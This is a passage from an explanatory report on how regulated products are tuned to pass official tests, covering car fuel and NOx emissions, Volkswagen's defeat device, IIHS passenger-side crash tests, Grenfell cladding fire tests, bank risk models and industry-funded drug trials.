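ACEA, the European carmakers' association, objected to the ICCT's 2024 edition, which relied on the German logs. According to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, ACEA called the data "not fully representative" and said there was too little fuel-meter data to show a trend.

The objection that the sample is unrepresentative is now much weaker. The June 2026 edition adds meter readings from nearly eight million cars, whose weighted average official value is within 1 g/km of the figure for the whole EU fleet. The carmakers were right that volunteers with private cars are not typical, but correcting for this made the gap bigger. In *Towards zero CO2 emissions*, Commission researchers used the same kind of data and found broadly similar results for combustion cars, but somewhat smaller gaps for plug-in hybrids than the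 ICCT found. The point about trends is still reasonable for combustion cars, where the meters show the gap rising by only 1.5 points in three years. It is hard to apply to plug-in hybrids, whose gap grew by well over 100 points in the same period.

Industry groups also argue that drivers charge more where public charging is cheap and widespread, as in Sweden and Finland, and that governments should improve charging instead of penalising the cars. The claim about drivers is plausible, but it supports a utility factor that follows actual charging. If charging improves, regular updates based on meter data will lower official values again.

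### Correcting the assumption

The first of the EU's two cuts to the utility factor took effect in 2025. The second, usually called the 2027 correction, was due to apply to newly approved models from November 29, 2026. The plug-in hybrid figures above are for cars registered before 2025, so they don't show how well the first cut worked. Peter Mock, who runs the ICCT in Europe, thinks it was not enough, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026).

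On November 28, one day before the second step was due, the European Commission proposed to postpone it until January 1, 2030. The postponement would apply retroactively to plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km. Fakti.bg's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids* reports that the Commission wants to encourage longer ranges and give manufacturers time to invest. In its draft, the Commission acknowledges a "significant difference" between real and official emissions. From 2030 it would regularly update the utility factors using data from the road.

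The exemption is odd, since cars with long ranges already get the highest assumed electric share. The Commission's reasoning holds only if owners of these cars use the extra range. T&E's *Smoke screen* disputes that long-range models are a solution, while the German carmakers' association welcomed the delay. Potter's *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* points out that the proposal was not yet law at the end of November. The member states and the European Parliament can object, and LeRaffl reports that a committee of national representatives was due to vote on December 8.

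The EU has also planned a more general remedy. A 2019 law told the Commission to use the meters to assess, by 2026 at the latest, a mechanism that would stop the gap from growing. The mechanism would adjust each manufacturer's result from 2030. Díaz and colleagues would do this by tightening targets in proportion to the growth in the gap, and think the data would allow a start in 2027. In a simple version:

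corrected target = target × (1 + gap in the base year) ÷ (1 + gap now)

If the target were 93.6 g/km and the gap had grown from 18 percent in the base year to 19 percent now, the corrected target would be 92.8 g/km. A manufacturer would no longer gain by cutting its official values faster than its real emissions, because its target would fall as the gap rose. The correction would cover legal gaming, unrepresentative conditions and changes in driving without anyone having to identify which one caused the gap. Firms may find this unfair, because they would be held responsible for their customers' habits as well as their own engineering. The correction would also leave the base-year gap in place, so if that year were 2021, plug-in hybrids could go on emitting more than three times their official value without any correction.

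In June, Díaz and colleagues described the Commission's assessment as still to be completed, and the political debate has since shifted in the carmakers' favour. The European Parliament is revising the CO2 targets, and an early draft proposed suspending future corrections to the utility factor. On November 4 its environment committee voted 48 to 30 to lower the 2035 target for cars from a 100 percent cut to an 87.5 percent cut, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure*. Leroy (2026), in *Industrie automobile : le Parlement européen assouplit les objectifs de CO2 pour 2035*, reports that plug-in hybrids would also benefit from new provisions. The full Parliament was expected to vote in December.

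Both corrections rely on data that regulators did not have in the NEDC years. From November 29, 2026, new car models have to send their meter readings to the manufacturer wirelessly, which should fix the shortage of data on recent cars. But the record for plug-in hybrids suggests that good data will not be enough. The Commission already knew the size of the error when it proposed to keep the assumption unchanged for another three years.

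### Two numbers for one car

In the United States, the EPA corrects fuel-economy figures for real driving only on the label that buyers see. Manufacturers' compliance with fleet standards still depends on the older city and highway cycles. If a car achieves 40 miles per gallon on those cycles but its label shows 30, the manufacturer counts the 40 towards its target.

This arrangement makes corrections easier. If drivers start to use more fuel, the EPA can lower the figures on the labels without changing any firm's legal position, so firms have less financial reason to resist. In Europe the same official value appears on the label, determines a manufacturer's penalties and, in many countries, sets the buyer's tax. A more accurate value therefore costs manufacturers or buyers money.

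Correcting the label leaves the standard itself unchanged, however. If the ratio of laboratory to road figures stays at 40 to 30, the regulator can compensate by setting the standard a third higher. But if manufacturers adapt their cars to the old cycles, so that a car scoring 40 in the laboratory gets only 27 on the road, buyers may get an accurate label while the fleet standard slowly loses its effect. The American system therefore needs checks on real cars, as the European one does.

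In CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), Uwe Tietge of the ICCT, who co-wrote the 2026 study, said the gap had grown much less in the United States than in Europe because independent testing of vehicles already on the road had been standard practice there for years. The comparison can't show how much these checks contributed, because American labels were already adjusted, and American cars and fuel taxes also differ from Europe's.

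## Can products be built to pass? Diesel engines and crash tests

Fuel records show that cars use more fuel on the road than in the test, but they rarely show what engineers did to create the gap. After a crash test, by contrast, an engineer can take off the bumper and see how the car was built. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, rates new models by crashing them. It cannot approve or ban cars, but a good rating helps sell them, so manufacturers prepare for its tests much as they do for official ones.

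In 2012 IIHS added a "small overlap" test, in which a car travelling at 40 mph hits a rigid barrier with only a quarter of its width. The test simulates a car's front corner hitting a tree or a utility pole. The barrier misses the strong beams behind the middle of the bumper, so the passenger compartment absorbs much of the impact. At first, about 10 percent of the models IIHS tested earned a "good" rating, and 40 percent were "poor".

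Manufacturers responded quickly. *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) describes three approaches: reinforcing the compartment, adding parts around the wheel that absorb energy, and adding parts that push the car sideways off the barrier. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

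### The side that nobody tested

IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side, because every car has a driver but many carry no passenger. In 2016 its engineers took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and ran the same test on the passenger side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one would have earned a good rating.

| Model | Passenger-side rating | Did the two sides look the same? | Passenger side compared with driver side |
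|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Yes | Slightly weaker |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Yes | Almost identical structure, but the driver dummy's head slid between two airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Yes | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Yes | Much more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Yes | Much more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | No | 10 inches more intrusion; the pillar holding the door hinges tore off |
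| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | No | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

Intrusion is how far the crash pushes parts of the car into the space where people sit. The engineers could see that the RAV4 and the Rogue had extra structure on only one side. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical even without their bumper covers. IIHS thinks their makers probably used a stronger material, or a few more millimetres of it, on the driver's side. An inspector could easily miss such a change, and only a crash would reveal it.

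The ratings make the problem look slightly more widespread than it was. Four of the seven cars were clearly weaker on the passenger side. The small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation between tests. Also, no car is perfectly symmetrical, because the mountings for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's footwell.

The engineers also ran an older test, in which 40 percent of the car's width hits the barrier, on the passenger side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well. Becky Mueller, who led the study, said that manufacturers sell many of these models worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run the older test on the other side of the car. Nobody but IIHS ran the small overlap test. Two cars are a small sample, but the results suggest that the RAV4's maker strengthened whichever sides someone was going to test.

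None of this broke any rule, and IIHS shares the responsibility. David Zuby, its chief research officer, said it had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly. Drivers seem to have benefited. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compares deaths in frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020, adjusting for vehicle type and weight and for who was driving. A driver in a good-rated vehicle was 12 percent less likely to die than one in a poor-rated vehicle. The adjustment may miss other ways in which good-rated cars are safer. On the other hand, the study had to include all frontal crashes, because federal records don't identify small overlap ones, where the benefit is probably larger.

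IIHS did not begin rating the passenger side until 2017, when it also required at least an acceptable passenger-side rating for its highest 2018 award. In the first group of 13 midsize cars, 10 earned a good rating, according to Automotive Fleet's *10 Cars Excel in IIHS Passenger-Side Crash Test* (2017). The industry had warning from the 2016 study, and "clearly, some manufacturers were paying attention," Mueller said in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017).

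Others were slower. Ford had reinforced the Escape from the 2017 model year, but only on the driver's side. Autoblog's *2018 Ford Escape crossover flunks passenger side crash test* (2018) reports that the pillar on the passenger side moved 10 inches into the car, compared with 5 on the driver's side, and that the curtain airbag did not deploy. But five of the seven small SUVs in a 2018 round earned a good rating, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. By 2023 virtually every vehicle that IIHS tested was rated good on both sides.

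The new test was as fixed and as public as the old one, and it worked because it covered the missing side. IIHS has repeatedly closed gaps this way. According to IIHS (2025), in 2019 it introduced a daylight test of whether cars brake for pedestrians. It added a night-time test in 2022 after finding that most systems worked poorly in the dark, when most fatal pedestrian crashes happen. It also replaced its side-impact test with one involving 82 percent more crash energy. All 20 small SUVs in one group had earned a good rating in the old side test, but their results in the new one varied widely, according to IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test*.

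### Truck engines on the highway

Unlike a steel pillar, which can't be strong in a test and weak afterwards, a computer-controlled engine can behave differently from one minute to the next. Its designers have a reason to make it do so. Injecting fuel earlier usually reduces a diesel engine's fuel use, but it also makes combustion hotter and produces more nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and irritate the lungs.

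In the 1990s an American truck engine had to meet its NOx limit on the Federal Test Procedure, an official 20-minute simulation of stop-and-go city driving, but long-distance trucks spend most of their time at a steady speed on the highway. According to the Justice Department's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), engines from seven manufacturers, which together held 95 percent of the American market, met the limit on the test but emitted up to three times as much on the highway. DieselNet explains that the engines' electronic controls switched to a mode that saved fuel and raised NOx.

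The EPA found the problem in 1997, when it tested one company's engine. The government estimated that the manufacturers had sold 1.3 million such engines, and that they emitted over 1.3 million tons of excess NOx in 1998 alone, as much as 65 million cars would have emitted. The government called the software a defeat device, which American law forbids.

In October 1998 the companies agreed to pay $83.4 million in civil penalties, then the largest ever for breaking an environmental law. They also agreed to spend more than $850 million on cleaner engines, repairs and testing, and $109.5 million on other projects to cut NOx. The penalties came to about $64 per engine. A truck that drives 100,000 miles a year at 6 miles per gallon burns nearly 17,000 gallons, so at $1 a gallon an engine that uses 1 percent less fuel saves its owner more than twice the penalty every year. The whole package cost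 about $800 per engine, a stronger deterrent, but it included work on cleaner engines that the companies would soon have had to do anyway.

The manufacturers settled without admitting that they had broken the law. According to Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'*, they said the EPA had known about their engines' behaviour. The government alleged in its complaint that they had not adequately disclosed this behaviour. No court decided who was right, and the case shows how hard it can be to tell a defeat device from tuning. The software only had to respond to steady highway speeds, which the test left out, so it did not need to detect a test. A few years earlier, GM had settled a similar case for $45 million involving 500,000 Cadillacs that emitted more carbon monoxide when the climate control was on.

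The settlement required the engine makers to pass additional tests and led to emission standards for trucks in use. As part of the settlement, engineers at West Virginia University helped develop equipment for measuring emissions from moving vehicles. According to Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers’ 1998 Battle With EPA*, one of them, David Carder, later led the team that exposed Volkswagen.

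### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were designing a diesel car for the United States, where a stricter NOx limit was about to apply. They concluded that they could not meet the limit with a car that enough Americans would buy, so they decided to cheat. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes the software they wrote, which Volkswagen put into about 590,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2016.

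The software compared the car's movements with the published test cycles. If they matched, the car ran in what the engineers called "dyno mode", after the dynamometer, or laboratory rollers. Its emission controls then worked fully and it met the limit. Otherwise it ran in "street mode" and emitted up to 40 times the limit.

Volkswagen's software monitored inputs including the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to an EPA notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. These inputs make a test fairly easy to detect, because a car on rollers can reach 90 km/h without anyone touching the steering wheel, and few drivers will by chance match a published speed trace second by second.

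Around 2012 parts of the exhaust system began to fail, and the engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in dyno mode. In 2014 they reversed the logic, so that a car started in street mode and switched to dyno mode only when it detected a test. They also made the software use the angle of the steering wheel to recognise tests. Volkswagen installed both changes in cars that customers already owned, and told regulators that the update would improve durability and emissions.

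Volkswagen was not the only carmaker with such software. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues argue that standardising emissions tests gave manufacturers an opportunity to evade them. They searched about 900 versions of engine software and found a potential defeat device in more than 400. The Fiat 500X used a cruder method, a timer that limited the emission controls to the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. That would cover all of the NEDC, which takes about 20 minutes, but not the last 3 minutes and 20 seconds of the WLTP, which are among the fastest. A longer official test would therefore have exposed Fiat's timer, but Volkswagen could have programmed its software to recognise the new cycle.

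### Three cars on Californian roads

The study that exposed Volkswagen measured only three diesel cars. The ICCT hired the West Virginia team to test them on ordinary roads. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, first checked the cars' computers for faults and found none. They fitted each car with a portable emissions measurement system, which samples and analyses the exhaust as the car moves, and drove it over five routes in California that included highways, city streets and mountain roads.

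One car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third stayed at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads, where it emitted about 10 times as much. The university later confirmed that the two worst cars were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

Both Volkswagens had also run the official city cycle on rollers at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator. They emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre, against a limit of about 0.043. The worse car emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as on the rollers. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions, so a cold start could not explain the difference.

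Drivers also took one of the Volkswagens on a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but fell below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. The car's equipment could therefore clean the exhaust outside the laboratory.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of fraud, and warned that their conclusions applied only to the three cars they tested. They were right to be careful, because the third car emitted ten times the limit in the hills, and nobody could tell from that figure alone whether the cause was a defeat device or emission controls that worked poorly on climbs.

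Finding the cause of the excess emissions took much longer than detecting them. For more than 18 months after the study, the Californian regulator and the EPA tested cars and asked increasingly specific questions, while Volkswagen's employees supplied data that pointed to innocent technical faults. The EPA formally accused the company on September 18, 2015. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*.

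The criminal and civil penalties of $4.3 billion came to about $7,300 per car. Two earlier settlements, worth $15.7 billion, raised the total to about $34,000 per car, probably more than most of the cars had cost. Nobody can say whether expecting such a penalty would have deterred Volkswagen's managers, but they had good reason not to expect one, because the truck engine makers had paid much less.

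### Why years of official tests missed it

The EPA already tested used cars as well as new ones, but it ran the used cars on rollers through published cycles, so the software recognised those tests too. A check on products in use has to test customers' products under the conditions in which they are used.

Outside groups discovered Volkswagen's cheating, while the EPA relied on older test methods that the software could fool, according to The Hill's *Watchdog*. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) concludes that controls the agency added after the scandal now give "reasonable assurance" of detecting fraud. The inspector general's office is part of the EPA, and the new controls would be proven only if the agency caught another cheat before outsiders did.

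One useful check is to change the test slightly. If a laboratory runs the official cycle with a warm engine instead of a cold one, or 10 percent faster, and NOx emissions triple, the emission controls must be working differently, because the engine is doing nearly the same work. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method for doing this without access to the car's software, so outsiders can use it. The method can identify suspicious behaviour, but the manufacturer may still have a legitimate explanation, such as protecting the engine.

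### Europe takes the test onto the road

Before the Volkswagen scandal broke, European regulators knew that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, and they had begun to plan an on-road test. The scandal gave governments a reason to agree on the test's details. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a "real driving emissions" test, which uses portable equipment, as well as the laboratory test.

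A driver takes the car into ordinary traffic for 90 to 120 minutes, without a fixed speed trace, and divides the time about equally between town, country roads and motorways. The rules limit things such as temperature, altitude and how hard the driver accelerates. Within those limits, the traffic, weather and route vary from test to test. The manufacturer knows the range of conditions to expect, but cannot program a car to recognise one particular drive.

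The laboratory limit for a diesel car is 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. The rules allow the car to emit more on the road, up to a multiple of that limit called the conformity factor.

| Applies to new models from | Conformity factor | NOx allowed on the road, in mg/km |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 (originally 1.5) | 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

Portable analysers are less precise than laboratory ones and might show 85 mg/km for a car that emits 78, so some allowance is reasonable. An allowance of 110 percent was much larger than any plausible measurement error and was mainly a concession that gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars.

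Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which were struggling to meet air-quality limits, challenged it in court. They argued that the European Commission had in effect raised a limit that the European Parliament and the member states had set. In December 2018 the EU's General Court agreed, ruling that the Commission had no power to change the limit. It annulled the factors but left them in place temporarily to avoid harming manufacturers and buyers.

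The Commission, Germany and Hungary appealed. In January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned the judgment because the cities had no right to sue. The cities had argued that the rules would stop them from banning cars that met the factors, but the court held that type approval did not limit a city's power to restrict traffic. It did not decide whether the Commission was entitled to set the factors, which stayed in force throughout.

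Later in 2022 the Court of Justice considered whether an update that replaced Volkswagen's original cheating software was itself a defeat device. The updated software ran one of the main NOx controls fully only when the outside air was between 15 and 33°C. Average temperatures in Austria and Germany are well below 15°C, so the control worked at reduced strength for much of the year. The court ruled that the software was a defeat device, and that protecting the engine could not justify a device that operated for most of the year.

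The next set of rules, Euro 7, was due to apply to newly approved car models from November 29, 2026. In 2022 the Commission had proposed lowering the NOx limit for diesels to 60 mg/km, the same as for petrol cars, and testing cars in a wider range of driving conditions. After objections from manufacturers and several governments, the final law kept the diesel limit at 80 mg/km and largely kept the existing test conditions. But it requires cars to meet their limits for longer, up to 10 years or 200,000 km, and to carry on-board systems that monitor their exhaust emissions. Regulators could eventually use these systems to track emissions across whole fleets, as they use the fuel meters to track fuel consumption.

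### What happened to emissions

Before the on-road test was introduced, even diesel cars without Volkswagen's software emitted far more NOx on the road than the limit allowed. In 2014 the ICCT reported on-road tests of 15 modern diesels, some of them certified to American standards. On average they emitted about seven times the 80 mg/km limit in Euro 6, a European standard. In 2016 Britain's Department for Transport published tests of 37 diesel models. Those built to Euro 6 averaged about 500 mg/km on the road, just over six times the limit. The department found no other manufacturer using software like Volkswagen's. Much of the excess came from emission controls that worked less well in cool weather. Manufacturers said this was necessary to protect the engine.

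In 2019 the German motoring club ADAC reported that diesels built for the on-road test emitted about three-quarters less NOx in its own measurements than earlier Euro 6 diesels. If the older cars typically emitted 500 mg/km, the British average, the newer ones would emit about 125 mg/km, although the British and ADAC tests used different methods. The tested cars were nearly new, and their emission controls may deteriorate. The on-road test probably wasn't the only cause of the improvement, because diesel's bad reputation and the threat of city bans also gave manufacturers a reason to clean up their cars.

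### Would a different test have caught them?

The fault in the crash tests was that IIHS had left out the passenger side. Once it announced a passenger-side test and specified every detail, nearly all cars passed within a few years, because a manufacturer has no cheap way to pass a crash test without building a stronger car. If IIHS had kept secret which side it would hit, manufacturers might have reinforced both sides a little sooner, from 2012, though probably on fewer models at first.

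The official test for truck engines left out highway driving. A second official test at steady speeds would have forced the manufacturers either to control NOx at those speeds or to write software that detected the test itself, which would have been much harder to defend as ordinary engineering.

Volkswagen crossed that line, and a wider set of published laboratory cycles would probably not have stopped it. Secret cycles might have defeated the original software, which looked for a known speed trace. They would have done less against the function added in 2014, which checked the steering wheel, because the wheel stays still on rollers at any speed. The only reliable test was one that the car could not distinguish from ordinary driving. Measurements of three cars with portable equipment found what years of laboratory testing had missed. The main failure was therefore the lack of checks in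 real use, although publishing the cycles made the fraud easy.

Road tests cost more than laboratory tests, and their results are harder to interpret. A car that emits 100 mg/km on one drive and 60 on the next may have met heavier traffic on the first, and a regulator that punished every high reading would punish some honest firms. European rules therefore set the road limit somewhat above the laboratory limit, which lets some excess emissions through. The problem mostly disappears when the excess is large, because ordinary traffic does not make a car emit 30 times the limit.

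## Do applicants' own protocols mislead more? Cladding, bank models and drug trials

Volkswagen's engineers beat a test that officials had written. To find out whether applicants' own protocols mislead more, someone would have to put the same products through both kinds of test and count the bad ones that each let through. Nobody seems to have done quite that, but three industries offer evidence close enough to be useful. In British construction, firms chose which wall a laboratory would burn. Banks choose the models that rate their own loans, and drug companies choose nearly everything about a trial.

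### One fire test, many walls

A fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people on June 14, 2017. It spread up the building mainly because of the outer panels, which had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns well, between two thin sheets of aluminium. Foam insulation behind the panels contributed. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) devotes a volume to how manufacturers tested and sold these materials.

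Official guidance gave builders two main ways to insulate the outside of a building over 18 metres tall. They could use a material of "limited combustibility", which ruled out plastic foam, or show that the whole wall had met the BR 135 criteria in a fire test called BS 8414. For this test, a laboratory builds a large section of wall and lights a fire at the bottom to imitate flames coming out of a window. The wall fails if thermocouples higher up record more than 600°C or if flames go over the top.

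The method is the same for everyone, but the manufacturer decides what wall to build. This is reasonable, because real walls differ, but it means that a result applies only to the wall that the laboratory burned. Celotex, which made foam insulation, knew how much the rest of the wall mattered. In November 2013 one of its employees, Jonathan Roper, estimated the chances of passing with the same foam in three different walls:

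| Outer panels | Barriers in the gap behind the panels | Estimated chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium with a plastic core | Improved | Less than 50% |
| Panels that barely burn | Standard | 80% |
| Cement particle board | Standard | 90% |

Celotex picked the second wall, which failed on February 14, 2014, when flames went over the top after 26 minutes. For the next test, the company made most of the outer panels thicker and narrowed the gaps between them. It also added boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn, at the top of the wall and next to the thermocouples used to judge the result. Thinner panels covered these boards so that the surface stayed level. The wall passed on May 2, and the test report did not mention the magnesium oxide.

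Celotex then sold the foam for tall buildings under a new name, RS5000. At Grenfell it was installed behind aluminium panels with a plastic core, a combination that Roper had given less than an even chance. Celotex withdrew the test in January 2018 and admitted to "differences" between the tested wall and its description, according to Inside Housing. In Designing Buildings' *Product manufacturers respond to Grenfell inquiry phase 2 final report*, the company says later independent tests showed that the wall described in its marketing met the criteria. If so, the hidden boards may have been unnecessary, but Grenfell had a different wall from the one in the marketing.

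Kingspan, a larger competitor, had passed the test earlier, in May 2005, with a wall containing its K15 foam behind cement particle board. It had hoped for a report that would cover other walls too, but the laboratory would not write one. Kingspan still told customers that K15 itself had passed and was suitable for any building over 18 metres. In 2006 it changed the foam's chemistry and foil facing but kept using the 2005 result. No wall containing the new foam met the criteria until 2015.

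Kingspan also claimed a rating for how little flame spreads across a surface, but it had tested only the foil, stuck to a board that could not burn. One of its employees called this "a bit of a cheat". In July 2014 a wall with a trial version of K15 passed. Kingspan never sold the trial version but used the result to sell the standard one. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes the company's conduct as "deeply entrenched and persistent dishonesty".

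### The people who should have noticed

The laboratory was the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government body privatised in 1997. Its procedures required staff to compare the wall with the drawings, and this check would have revealed the extra boards in the second Celotex test. Philip Clark, the technician in charge, denied knowing about them, but the Grenfell Tower Inquiry did not believe him. The panels covering the boards were a different colour from the rest, leaving a red band across the wall, which stood in the laboratory for 17 days. After the first test failed, Clark had also discussed ways to improve the design.

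BRE sometimes resisted its customers. In 2006 it complained about a Kingspan leaflet that called K15 certified, and Kingspan withdrew the leaflet. But after a K15 wall failed badly in December 2007, BRE agreed to report only that the wall as a whole had not met the criteria. According to The Construction Index, BRE staff had told Kingspan privately that the foam kept burning after they put out the fire that ignited it. The Inquiry concluded that BRE, which manufacturers paid to run the tests, had sacrificed rigour and independence to its finances.

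Builders rarely read test reports and relied on certificates instead. In 2009 LABC, an organisation of local building inspectors, issued one that wrongly said K15 could be considered a material of limited combustibility. LABC had given the assessment to David Jones, an inspector in Herefordshire, a rural county with no buildings over 18 metres. He had no training in fire testing and said so, but LABC told him he could rely on an existing certificate from another body, the British Board of Agrément. He met two Kingspan managers and read the certificate and a brochure, but never saw a test report. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that both certifying bodies had let Kingspan negotiate the wording of their certificates.

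A single standard wall, specified by the government, would have stopped Celotex from adding boards and Kingspan from choosing cement panels. It would have let builders compare insulation products fairly. But they would have learned little from it about how the same foam performed behind different panels, which was what mattered at Grenfell. In 2018 the British government went further and banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall in England.

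### Banks that rate their own loans

A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses do not fall on depositors. Under the international Basel rules, the basic requirement is 8 percent of the loan multiplied by a risk weight. The standard weight for a company without a credit rating is 100 percent, so a €1 million loan to such a company needs €80,000 of capital.

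Since 2007 European banks have been able to ask supervisors for permission to use their own models instead. The model estimates how likely the borrower is to default within a year, and an official formula turns the estimate into a weight. If the probability is 1 percent, the formula gives a weight of about 92 percent for a typical company loan and a capital requirement of €74,000. At 0.5 percent, the weight is 70 percent and the requirement €56,000. A bank that reports 0.5 percent when the true probability is 1 percent therefore holds about a quarter less capital than it should.

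Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, concluded from individual loans in Germany that banks used the rules to lower their capital requirements. Banks systematically underreported risk, and those with the most to gain did so more. In a 2014 working paper with the same title, the economists estimated that the models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the models defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under the standard rules, but had significantly lower risk weights. They also carried higher interest rates, which suggests that the people setting the rates knew the loans were risky.

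A financial crisis began soon after German banks started to use the models, and many forecasts look too optimistic after a crisis. Because the banks introduced the models in stages, the economists could compare loans under both sets of rules in the same conditions. A general failure of forecasting also does not explain why the error was larger where the reward was larger. This is probably the best direct evidence that a calculation designed by the applicant misleads more than an official one. It is less clear that the standard weights were accurate. A rule that gives nearly every unrated company the same weight doesn't reward a bank for understating risk, but it rewards the bank for lending to the riskiest of them, which pay the most interest.

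The German supervisors had approved these models and, like the regulator in the persuasion example, knew why banks wanted them. But that regulator also knew how often the applicant's test passed bad products, while the supervisors could learn how accurate the models were only after loans defaulted.

### The Basel floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, agreed on a limit called the output floor. A bank may still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted loans and other assets must be at least 72.5 percent of what the standard rules would give. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, describes this as a lower bound on the divergence between the two methods.

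The floor works well against extreme results and badly against moderate ones. Suppose that the standard calculation gives €100 billion for each of three banks:

| | What an accurate model would give | What the bank's model gives | What counts under the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | €60 billion | €60 billion | €72.5 billion |
| Bank B | €90 billion | €60 billion | €72.5 billion |
| Bank C | €90 billion | €75 billion | €75 billion |

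Bank A is honest and safe, and the floor makes it hold more capital than its risks require. Bank B understates its risks by €30 billion, and the floor corrects less than half of that. Bank C understates its risks by €15 billion, and the floor has no effect. According to *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, Basel Committee figures show that the floor will affect almost a quarter of banks by 2028, compared with 6 percent at the end of 2021.

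The European Union has applied the floor since January 1, 2025, but is phasing it in until 2032, according to Mondaq. During that time, banks may use a reduced standard weight of 65 percent for unrated companies if they estimate the probability of default at 0.5 percent or less. For these loans, the floor is effectively 47 percent of the normal standard weight (0.725 × 65), and it depends on the kind of estimate that banks in Germany underreported. In November 2026, *Rewriting the output floor* compared options for reform in the EU and found that making the transitional relief permanent would cut capital requirements the most by 2033. CEPS argues against weakening the floor, partly because it sees no evidence that capital requirements have limited lending in the euro area.

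Britain published its final rules in January 2026, and they were due to take effect on January 1, 2027, two years later than first planned, according to Eurofi (2026). The phase-in ends on January 1, 2030, according to KPMG.

The largest American banks currently calculate their capital requirements both with their own models and with a standard method, and have to meet the stricter result. In March 2026 regulators proposed to abolish the model-based calculation for most risks and keep a single, more detailed standard one, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. The proposal has no general 72.5 percent floor because few model-based calculations would remain for it to limit. It would also lower the largest banks' capital requirements by up to 4.8 percent, so a regulator can take the choice of method away from firms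 and still weaken the rule.

In a research brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, Behn, Haselmann and Vig wrote that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability. They doubted that making the models still more complex would help.

### Who pays for the trial

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. It mainly measured how often a study's results and conclusions favoured the product.

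Studies with industry funding reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as independent studies. If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured the product, about 64 out of 100 industry studies would (margin of error 58 to 69). Favourable conclusions were 1.34 times as common in industry studies. The conclusions of industry papers matched their results 0.83 times as often as those of other papers. Lundh and colleagues found no significant difference in how often studies reported favourable results on side effects, but the margin of error was so wide (0.64 to 2.93) that they could have missed a large one.

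The review does not show how much sponsors exaggerate. Global Family Doctor notes that 19 papers compared the size of the benefit, but that their data were too varied to combine.

Carelessness does not explain the difference well. The journal version of the review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), found that industry trials did about as well as others at assigning patients randomly, following them up and reporting the planned outcomes. They did better at blinding, or keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias that the standard quality checks do not explain.

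Some of this "bias" may be harmless. Companies pay for large trials of drugs with encouraging early results and drop those with poor ones, so the drugs in industry trials may be better on average. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called its findings "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases results, in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). The review gives strong evidence of a difference but weaker evidence of its cause.

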